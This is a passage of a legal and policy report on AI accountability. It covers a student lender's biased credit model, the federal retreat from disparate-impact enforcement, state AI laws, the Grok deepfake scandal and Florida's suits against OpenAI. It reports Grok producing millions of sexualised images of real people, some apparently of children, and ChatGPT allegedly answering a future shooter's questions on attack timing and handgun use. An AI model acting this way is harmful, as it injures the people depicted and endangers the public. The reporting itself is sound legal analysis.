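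Borrowers get more information than job applicants because a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. Borrowers may still be unable to see how the lender's model treats other people, but a public enforcer can demand the model, its inputs and its results.

### Massachusetts and the student lender Earnest

Massachusetts used this power against Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025, Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement over the models Earnest used to decide who could borrow and on what terms.

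One input was the cohort default rate of the applicant's college, meaning the share of its former students who had defaulted on their federal loans. If two applicants had the same income, savings and credit history, but 3% of borrowers from the first applicant's college had defaulted and 12% from the second's, the second applicant would get a lower score because of other people's defaults. Campbell alleged that this input disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Until 2023 Earnest also automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, which created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

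The legal theory combined the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, with the state's consumer protection law. Campbell alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, trained them on arbitrary human decisions, and given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. The state could therefore object to how Earnest built and supervised its models as well as to their results.

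Besides paying the money, Earnest agreed to adopt written policies for its AI models, test them for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general on its compliance. These terms resemble the duties an AI-specific statute might impose in advance, but they bind only Earnest. The company did not admit wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court considered its likely defence that a college's default rate helps to predict whether a borrower will repay. The state could have answered that the applicant's own income and payment history would predict repayment equally well, with less effect on Black and Hispanic borrowers.

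### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies once supported such cases. The EEOC signed the 2023 pledge to apply existing law to automated systems, and Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* reports that the agency filed a brief supporting Mobley before the 2024 ruling. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A president can tell agencies which cases to drop, although he cannot repeal Title VII.

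The EEOC had already removed its AI hiring guidance from its website in January 2025. That September it told staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. A later enforcement plan confirmed that it would no longer investigate such complaints, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency also voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records.

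In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also voted two to one to propose ending the annual reports in which employers summarise their workers' race and sex. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* points out that both sides in a discrimination case can use this information. The reports can show that a workforce differs sharply from the people who apply, though not how a hiring tool scored anyone. Seyfarth notes that the reporting requirement remains in force until the agency adopts a final rule.

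Credit regulators moved in the same direction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it finalised the change in April 2026. A state bringing a future case like the one against Earnest would have less support from federal rules and have to rely more on state law.

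The Justice Department supplied the legal argument for the retreat in the June 2026 opinion, which the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested. The Office of Legal Counsel mainly objects that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who passed.

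This objection applies to hiring software too. In the four-fifths example, the employer could reach a ratio of 0.80 by lowering the pass mark for women until six more passed, but that would be disparate treatment. It could instead remove the penalty for employment gaps for all applicants. Defenders of disparate impact see this second change as what the law is meant to produce. The Office of Legal Counsel is suspicious even of neutral changes if an employer makes them to alter the racial balance.

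The opinion would keep the claim but make it much harder to win. An employer would only need to show that a practice was a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and tests and similar requirements would be presumed related to the job. A machine-learning model could often meet that standard, because developers train such models to find patterns that predict something an employer wants. Earnest might also have met it if the same approach had applied to lending.

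The opinion does not bind courts or private claimants. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quotes a lawyer who called it a shift in the federal government's position, with no change to the statute. Mobley can therefore continue his suit, although Workday could use the opinion's arguments against his race claim. Those arguments apply less to his age claim, because it comes under a different statute and the Constitution restricts distinctions by age far less than those by race. The opinion matters more for people who cannot sue on their own. Now that the EEOC no longer pursues disparate impact claims, they depend on private lawyers willing to finance years of litigation, or on a state attorney general.

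### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado set rules in advance with its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It was the first broad state law on AI discrimination, and it applied to AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, including disparate impact.

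Developers had to tell their customers about a system's risks and limits. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system at least once a year and tell people when one was in use. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision was entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct mistaken data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Only the state attorney general could enforce the Act, so an applicant in Mobley's position would have received an explanation but could not have sued for damages under it.

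None of these duties took effect in their original form. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the Act, and technology companies complained about its cost and vague definitions. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May the legislature replaced the Act with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new version drops the general duty of reasonable care and the annual assessments. It still requires notice to the people affected, an explanation of unfavourable decisions, and opportunities to correct data and ask for human review.

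The revised Act therefore deals mainly with evidence. A rejected applicant will learn that software played a part and some of the reasons for the rejection, which could help in a suit under Title VII or the age statute. But one person's explanation will not show the pass rates of men and women, which the annual assessments could have produced before anyone sued.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools each year, publish the ratios between groups' selection rates and notify candidates. The law does not require any particular ratio, so an employer could publish a figure of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although the figure would give potential claimants initial evidence for a case. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 a day for each violation.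 But the state comptroller found in a December 2025 audit that enforcement was weak. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

In a smaller step, Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Lin had reached much the same result under federal statutes by treating software and human screeners alike, but the Connecticut law settles the point there without years of argument.

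### The federal effort to displace state AI laws

State AI laws face opposition from the White House as well as from companies. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order criticising Colorado's Act by name, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. It also asked the FTC to explain when state laws requiring changes to truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. The FTC's later proposal on developers addresses that question.

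Supporters of blocking state AI laws argue that a company should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules for one model. Opponents reply that Congress has not replaced the state rules with a national one, so removing them would leave only existing law. They add that the same administration has withdrawn federal enforcement of the part of existing law best suited to software. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

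An executive order cannot override a state statute. That requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order targeted laws written for AI, so it poses less of a threat to general laws such as the Massachusetts consumer protection statute.

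## Sexual images made with AI: Grok and the writing of new offences

In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs, and it posted many of the results on the social network X, where anyone could count them. The victims therefore had evidence of how the software had treated other people, which Derek Mobley had little of in his case against Workday. But unlike Mobley, they did not always have a statute that fitted their complaint, because the law did not cover every step. In December 2025, neither US federal law nor English law made it a crime to create a fake nude image of an adult and keep it private.

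### The images and xAI's response

Grok's image tools became available to all users that December, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). A user could reply to someone's photograph on X with a short request, and Grok would publish an altered version. xAI had advertised a "spicy mode" for explicit material.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days from 29 December. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The *New York Times* estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

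*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats 23,000 as the minimum number of child sexual abuse images, but that estimate is uncertain. It rests on about 100 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone could move it by several thousand in either direction. The group also counted swimwear as sexualised, and a picture of a child in swimwear is not necessarily illegal.

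Musk promised "consequences" for people who made illegal content with Grok. On 9 January, xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, which, according to Virginia's lawsuit, "simply made that generation profitable". Five days later the company announced restrictions for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). It also blocked some requests in places where the images would be illegal.

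These measures did not end the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok still made sexualised images after users said the people in them had not consented. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the company's platform.

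### Which acts were already crimes

Whether a Grok image broke the law depended on who was in it, how much it showed and whether anyone shared it. The table shows US federal law and the law of England and Wales as they stood at the end of December 2025. Many American states had their own offences.

| Act | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual image of a real, identifiable child | Crime if it shows sexually explicit conduct | Crime if it is indecent |
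| Making a realistic sexual image of an invented child | Crime if it is obscene | Crime if it is indecent |
| Sharing a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Crime since May 2025, under certain conditions | Crime since January 2024 |
| Making a fake intimate image of an adult without sharing it | No specific offence | Offence passed by Parliament but not yet in force |
| Supplying a tool that can make such images | No specific offence | No specific offence |

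Many of the images that Grok's users requested put clothed women into bikinis. The federal offence of sharing an intimate image covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so it does not cover a bikini picture, however humiliating. English law also covers images of people in their underwear, but it is less clear when it covers swimwear. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images is therefore not a count of crimes.

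The threshold for an image of a child to be criminal is lower in England than in the United States. English juries decide whether an image is indecent by ordinary standards of propriety. Since 1994, English law has covered "pseudo-photographs", images that only look like photographs. The same law therefore applies to an offender who makes one with Grok as to someone who made one with a photo editor 30 years ago.

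The distinction between creating and sharing images can also make it harder for victims to sue. CalMatters (2026) quotes Sam Dordulian, a Los Angeles lawyer who represents deepfake victims. One of his clients, a nanny, alleges that her employer made sexual images of her from her Instagram photographs. She found the images on his iPad. Dordulian says she cannot use California's deepfake laws because they require distribution, so she has to sue for negligence or emotional distress instead. He adds that people who use "nudify" apps usually know their victims and may never send the images to anyone else.

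One argument for leaving private creation out of the criminal law is that an image that is never shared does not damage the victim's reputation. Another is that police would have to search private devices to find it. But the nanny suffered distress even though nothing was published, and every shared deepfake begins as a private file. Criminalising creation also lets prosecutors bring a charge without proving who shared the file.

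### Invented children and the First Amendment

American legislatures have less freedom than Parliament because the First Amendment protects most speech, including many sexual images. The leading case on computer-generated images of children is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In 1996 Congress had banned sexual images that "appear to be" of a child, even if no child was involved. The Supreme Court struck the ban down.

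In 1982, the Court had allowed governments to ban child pornography even when it was not obscene, mainly because making it involved abusing a child. In *Ashcroft*, it reasoned that an image made without a child records no such abuse. The government argued that offenders could use virtual images to groom children, and that prosecutors would struggle to tell real images from fake ones. The Court replied that the government could not ban lawful speech merely because someone might misuse it or because it resembled unlawful speech.

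*Ashcroft* is little help to Grok users who altered photographs of real children. The Supreme Court left in place a separate ban on altered images of identifiable children, observing that such images harm the children they show. Several federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions under that ban.

Congress used obscenity law to address sexual images of invented children, since the First Amendment does not protect obscene material. Under the Supreme Court's 1973 test, a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A 2003 statute makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess obscene images of children, and specifies that the child need not exist.

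Federal prosecutors applied that statute to generative AI in *United States v. Anderegg*. In 2024 they charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children who did not exist, which he had allegedly made with Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. They also charged him with sending obscene material to a 15-year-old boy.

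In February 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession count. The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the government cannot punish people merely for having obscene material in their own homes. A later decision denied that protection for images of real children, but Peterson concluded that it still applied to images of invented children. He let the other three counts proceed and rejected Anderegg's argument that a right to possess the images at home implied a right to make them there. The government appealed the dismissal to the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit.

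Peterson's reasoning leaves a smaller gap than the word "possession" suggests. Someone who types a prompt and saves the resulting image has also produced it, and can be charged with production. Someone who downloads an image from another person may be guilty of receiving it. The exception matters most when police find files on a home computer but cannot prove where they came from.

### The Take It Down Act and its 48-hour rule

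The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic images. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

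For a forgery of an adult, the prosecutor must also show that the publication caused, or was intended to cause, psychological, financial or reputational harm, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. Knowledge is easy to prove against a user who deliberately posts a fake nude of a colleague. The Act does not cover a user who makes such an image but does not publish it.

Grok made it less clear who publishes an image. Its own account posted the images, but a user had requested them in public, knowing that the reply would be public too. A prosecutor could argue that the user published the image through Grok, much as someone might use an automatic mailing service. Nobody at xAI had to approve the post, so it would be harder to prove that the company knowingly published it.

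The Act's other main provision requires platforms to give people a way to report intimate images and to remove a reported image within 48 hours. This duty covers deepfakes and copies of the image, according to an FTC notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). A victim whose request goes unanswered can complain to the agency on a dedicated website, as FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

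A breach counts as a violation of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek civil penalties for the first one. That removes one of the limits it faced with DoNotPay. In May 2026, as the duty took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

The removal duty took effect four months too late for the people whose pictures Grok altered in January, because Congress had given platforms a year to prepare. It would also have worked slowly, since each victim would have had to find an image before asking X to remove it. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok made more than half a million sexualised images every 48 hours.

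### The British offence of creating an image

Before the Grok images appeared, a statute of June 2025 had made it an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, but the government did not bring that provision into force until 6 February 2026. Criminal offences do not apply to earlier conduct, so prosecutors cannot use this one against people who made images in January and never shared them.

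According to Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, the new law also covers requesting the creation of such an image. This wording is useful in generative AI cases because a defendant might otherwise argue that Grok created the image and that they only asked for it.

In January 2026, the government also said it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to criminalise the supply of software designed to make intimate images without consent. The bill already proposed an offence for AI tools made or adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse. An offence based on a tool's design suits an app that only undresses people better than it suits Grok, which also writes code, answers questions and edits ordinary photographs. The Federal Trade Commission faced the same difficulty with Rytr's review generator, which had both honest and dishonest uses.

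Britain has since adopted its own 48-hour removal rule, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images.

### Charging the user or suing the company

So far, the criminal cases over Grok images have been against users. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn note on the blog Techdirt that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them to the US clearing house for child abuse reports. These cases fit existing offences because the user chose the photograph, typed the request and knew what they were asking for.

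xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, accepts this division of responsibility. In a statement quoted by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, the company said that people who attempt to create such material should face prosecution "to the fullest extent of the law". It said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In July 2026 it took one of its own users to court, accusing the man, who lives in South Carolina, of making sexual images of children with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was at the same time defending lawsuits that blamed it for what Grok made.

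A criminal case against the company would probably depend on what it knew. Federal offences involving sexual images of children generally require the defendant to know what the material shows, and no employee looks at each image before Grok posts it. General awareness that Grok was producing such images may not be enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack just by knowing that the group behind it used their services. But those companies had only hosted other people's posts, whereas Grok produced the images itself. That difference also weakens any defence based on Section 230.

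The company's records and staff could supply evidence of a guiltier state of mind. CalMatters reports that former X employees told Business Insider they had seen Grok generate illegal sexual material in 2025. Jennifer Gibson, who runs a group that finds lawyers for whistleblowers, says the employees would have had little protection if they had gone to the authorities. California's new AI whistleblower law covers only risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

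Civil claimants do not have to prove that the defendant had a criminal state of mind. Women whose pictures Grok altered filed a proposed class action in California on 23 January 2026. They allege that xAI knew of the danger and failed to install safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge refused xAI's request to pause the case or move it to Texas.

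In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued xAI under their consumer protection laws. Virginia says most large developers prevent their products from making sexualised images, and that xAI chose not to. Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily refer to someone underage. Virginia also alleges the company misled the public in January by saying it had stopped Grok from undressing real people, when users could still make it do so through its separate app and website.

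The claim about the January statements resembles the FTC's successful cases. To prove it, Virginia must compare what xAI said with what its product did, but need not show that the company committed a sexual offence. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and an order against further violations. But consumer protection law mainly protects people who use a product. Many of the women in the images never used Grok, and a penalty paid to the state would not compensate them.

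### The investigations in California, Britain and the European Union

California had a law that fit the facts more closely. AB 621, which took effect two weeks before Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to xAI, lets public prosecutors sue companies that "recklessly aid and abet" the distribution of sexual deepfakes, without having to prove that the person depicted suffered actual harm. A website that refuses to comply within 30 days can face penalties of $25,000 per violation.

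Recklessness is much easier to prove than knowledge of a particular image. By mid-January, newspapers and regulators around the world had told xAI what its users were doing. If xAI continued to offer the feature without adequate safeguards, a prosecutor could argue that it was aware of a serious risk and ignored it. xAI would point to the restrictions it introduced that month. Bonta acknowledged those steps but said their effect was unclear.

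Bonta opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) lists the laws he relied on, including the state's criminal law on child sexual abuse material and its general law on unfair business practices. He gave xAI five days to report what it was doing. In a separate letter, 35 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia asked xAI to remove existing images and let all X users stop Grok from editing their content, according to DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that in February Bonta was still investigating and was setting up an AI accountability programme in his office.

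Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering it, and remove it swiftly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The Act covers Grok on X because users there share content with each other. It covers a standalone chatbot only in some cases, such as when the chatbot searches the internet or produces pornography. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. Ofcom's powers could therefore cover an image made with Grok on X but not the same image made by the same model on the separate service.

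Nine months into the case, Ofcom had made no findings on illegal content. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records a smaller result from October. Ofcom had noticed that some X users could see pornography without proving their age, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok, and the company changed its systems. Ofcom then set that part of the inquiry aside for the time being to concentrate on illegal content.

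The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but it had not reached a decision by early December.

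### General offences or rules for AI tools

The new offences that apply to users mostly fill gaps in general criminal law. A person who makes a fake intimate image with scissors and a photocopier could commit the English offence of creating one, and the Take It Down Act covers the publication of genuine intimate photographs as well as fakes. Parliament and Congress could have written these offences before generative AI existed. AI made them more urgent because it lets someone with no skill produce an image in seconds.

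Rules aimed at suppliers are closer to AI-specific law. An EU ban on AI systems for "nudification" began to apply in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that adding such rules is better than enforcing existing ones, because the Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks Grok could pose to its users.

Shultz and colleagues support the ban and want further rules for app stores, payment companies and web hosts. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found links to deepfake pornography for 50 of them, including one in six of the women. That total includes old search results and pages that only advertise nudification tools. They found manipulated images of eight members, all women, that were still online. They also point out that stronger enforcement against X would leave a gap in the Digital Services Act. Its strictest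 duties apply to the largest platforms, while much of this material is on small sites, often based outside the EU.

The Grok case supports parts of both arguments. X was a large company that regulators could identify and fine, so a lack of legal duties explains little of the delay in Brussels. But Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone service because of a gap in the law, which faster enforcement would not close. Parliament could close the gap by extending the Online Safety Act to all chatbots, or by requiring any company that offers an image generator to take reasonable steps against illegal images.

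In the United States, such rules must also comply with the First Amendment. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick, who condemns both the apps and Grok's conduct, argues that the ban is probably unconstitutional because it is so broad. A law against sharing a fake nude of a particular person is easier to defend because it punishes a specific harm to an identifiable victim, whereas a ban on a tool can also prevent people from making images they have a right to make.

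## Violence after chatbot conversations: Florida against OpenAI

In the Grok cases, police have arrested users while regulators and civil claimants pursue the company. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further against OpenAI. He opened a criminal investigation into the company because ChatGPT had answered questions from a man accused of a mass shooting, then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. To convict OpenAI of aiding the shooting, prosecutors would have to prove that it intended to help. The civil claims require less, but Florida still has to connect a chatbot's answers to deaths that someone else deliberately caused.

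### The shooting and the investigation

On 17 April 2025, a gunman at Florida State University in Tallahassee killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and injured six other people. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student. Florida's *Complaint* against OpenAI and Sam Altman (2026) describes his alleged conversations with ChatGPT, relying largely on a lawsuit by the widow of one victim. He is said to have asked:

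- how many people a school shooting would have to kill to get national attention
- when the student union was busiest
- what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university, less than a day before the attack
- how a Glock handgun worked, minutes before it

ChatGPT answered these questions. But Florida does not quote any message in which Ikner said he was planning an attack, and many people could have an innocent reason to ask any one of the questions. They look much worse together, especially to someone who knows what happened next.

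Uthmeier announced an inquiry in a post on 9 April 2026, quoted in Fabbro's *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). His office would not say at first whether it was civil or criminal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter* (2026). Twelve days later, after prosecutors reviewed the chat logs, he announced a criminal investigation. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

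Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for charts showing who managed the company on three dates, including the day of the shooting. These records could show who was responsible for handling such threats and what they knew. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that Uthmeier was considering charges against the corporation itself. The investigation was still open when the state filed its civil suit in June.

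### Whether OpenAI could have aided a murder

Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier's announcement explains this rule but leaves out the mental state it requires. Under the state's standard jury instructions, the helper must have consciously intended the crime to happen, and must have said or done something intended to assist it. A friend who hands over a knife because he wants a stabbing to happen is an accomplice to it, but a shop assistant who sells a knife to a stranger is not, even if the stranger later stabs someone.

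ChatGPT cannot be an accomplice, because Florida law, like federal law, does not count software as a person. Treating it as a person would not settle whether it was guilty. A librarian who answered the same questions could be guilty of murder if they had worked out the plan and wanted it to succeed, but not if they had suspected nothing.

OpenAI is a legal person, but prosecutors would have to prove its intent through the intent of the people who work for it. In its account of the shooting, Florida does not say that any employee saw Ikner's messages beforehand. OpenAI knew that some users would ask about violence, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument based on general awareness in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the civil case over terrorists' use of social media. Proving wilful blindness would not help prosecutors much, because it can substitute for knowledge but not for a desire that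 the crime take place.

Florida's complaint also cites the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which comes closer to showing knowledge. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over violent content, and had considered contacting the police but decided against it. Employees who make such a decision know something about a particular user. They may have been careless, even badly so, but deciding not to call the police is very different from wanting the user to kill.

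Courts have found the necessary intent in a publisher once, in unusual circumstances. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. A federal appeals court let the case proceed despite the First Amendment. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI is very unlikely to make a similar concession.

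Prosecutors might do better with manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires reckless disregard for human life rather than intent to kill. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son shot and killed four students at his school. They had bought him the gun, and on the morning of the attack they did not take him home after the school showed them a violent drawing he had made. The Crumbleys knew a great deal about their son, but perhaps nobody at OpenAI had read its records of Ikner's conversations. A prosecutor would have to argue that releasing ChatGPT without better safeguards was itself reckless and caused these deaths.

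### Uthmeier's proposal for a new offence

WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Uthmeier said he would push for criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. At the time, he was still using existing law against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a new offence would be unnecessary if the company's conduct were already criminal.

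That argument has some force, but it would not decide a case. Officials sometimes ask for a new statute only to remove a doubt or raise a penalty, and a judge interprets the law as the legislature wrote it, regardless of what an attorney general later requests. Florida had already raised the penalty for AI-generated sexual images of children in March 2026, even though its prosecutors were already charging people over such images. But the defendants in those cases were users who plainly had the required mental state. In OpenAI's case the required mental state is missing, and the proposal looks like an attempt to avoid having to prove it.

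The new offence could not apply retroactively to the 2025 shooting. Its effect on later cases would depend on the mental state legislators chose. It would add little if they required intent. If they required no mental state at all, a company could be guilty because its chatbot gave a bank robber accurate directions to the bank. Recklessness would be a workable compromise, but juries would need some idea of which risks a chatbot company may reasonably take. Legislators could give them that guidance by setting AI-specific rules in advance, which would require particular safeguards and punish companies that leave them out.

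### The civil suit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the allegedly dangerous design of ChatGPT, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). The suit has ten counts, and all but the fraud count also name Altman. The state accuses him of personally pushing out GPT-4o without enough safety review.

| Claim | What Florida alleges | Main difficulty |
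|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection (four counts) | OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable, offered it to children without adequate age checks and collected young children's data without parental consent | Victims of a user's violence may never have used ChatGPT or seen its advertising |
| Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI tested ChatGPT too little and ignored its own scientists' warnings | Proving that this caused a user's crime |
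| Design defect | ChatGPT flatters users, prolongs conversations and volunteers dangerous suggestions | Separating a faulty design from objectionable content |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI did not warn that ChatGPT might encourage violence or self-harm, or cause dependence | A warning is unlikely to stop someone who wants to kill |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Proving that OpenAI knew this was false and that families relied on it |
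| Public nuisance | ChatGPT endangers public health and safety across the state | Courts disagree about applying nuisance law to lawful products |

The consumer protection counts do not require proof that OpenAI meant to deceive or harm anyone. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, and under the statute a violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

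To win that money, Florida would not have to prove anything about the shooting. The count on children's data depends on whether OpenAI knew young children were using the service and whether it got their parents' consent. The deception count depends on what OpenAI told the public, as in the FTC's case against DoNotPay. Florida complains, for instance, that advertisements show ChatGPT managing a farm and a tamale business without mentioning that it makes mistakes. OpenAI can answer that it warns users about errors elsewhere, and such warnings helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit. But a parent would not learn from a warning about wrong answers that a chatbot might encourage a depressed teenager to do something harmful.

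A nuisance claim would give the state a broader remedy, because a court could order OpenAI to remove the danger and pay for the damage to the public. Many states used this theory against opioid manufacturers, with mixed results. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, reasoning that nuisance law does not cover the marketing of lawful products.

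OpenAI has denied responsibility for the shooting and says ChatGPT only provided factual information. It also tried to move the civil suit to federal court because the count on children's data refers to a federal privacy statute. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports the state's reply that it cited the federal statute only to show a breach of Florida law. The federal court accepted that it had no jurisdiction and returned the case to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). At that point, in September, no judge had considered whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

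### Did the answers cause the deaths?

To recover damages for the shooting, Florida has to show that ChatGPT's answers made a difference. If Ikner could have found the student union's busy hours on the university's website, ChatGPT's answer about them probably changed nothing. A jury might think differently about its explanation of the handgun, given minutes before he used it, or about conversations that strengthened his wish to become notorious. Evidence about what else he read and when he decided to attack would matter more than any general study of chatbots.

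Florida must also deal with Ikner's own decision to shoot. A deliberate crime often breaks the legal connection between someone else's carelessness and the harm, but not if the crime was a foreseeable result of that carelessness. A landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries may be liable for the next one.

The complaint therefore lists other violence linked to ChatGPT, but much of it happened after the Tallahassee shooting in April 2025, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself later that year, and the Tumbler Ridge attack came in 2026. The explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 is more useful to the state. The man responsible had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, so OpenAI had at least one public warning three months before the shooting.

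A jury would then have to decide what a careful company would have done. Since 2024, ChatGPT has had a memory feature that lets it use earlier conversations to personalise its answers. Florida presents this feature as a way to keep users hooked, but the feature is also some evidence that OpenAI could have built a system to connect Ikner's separate questions.

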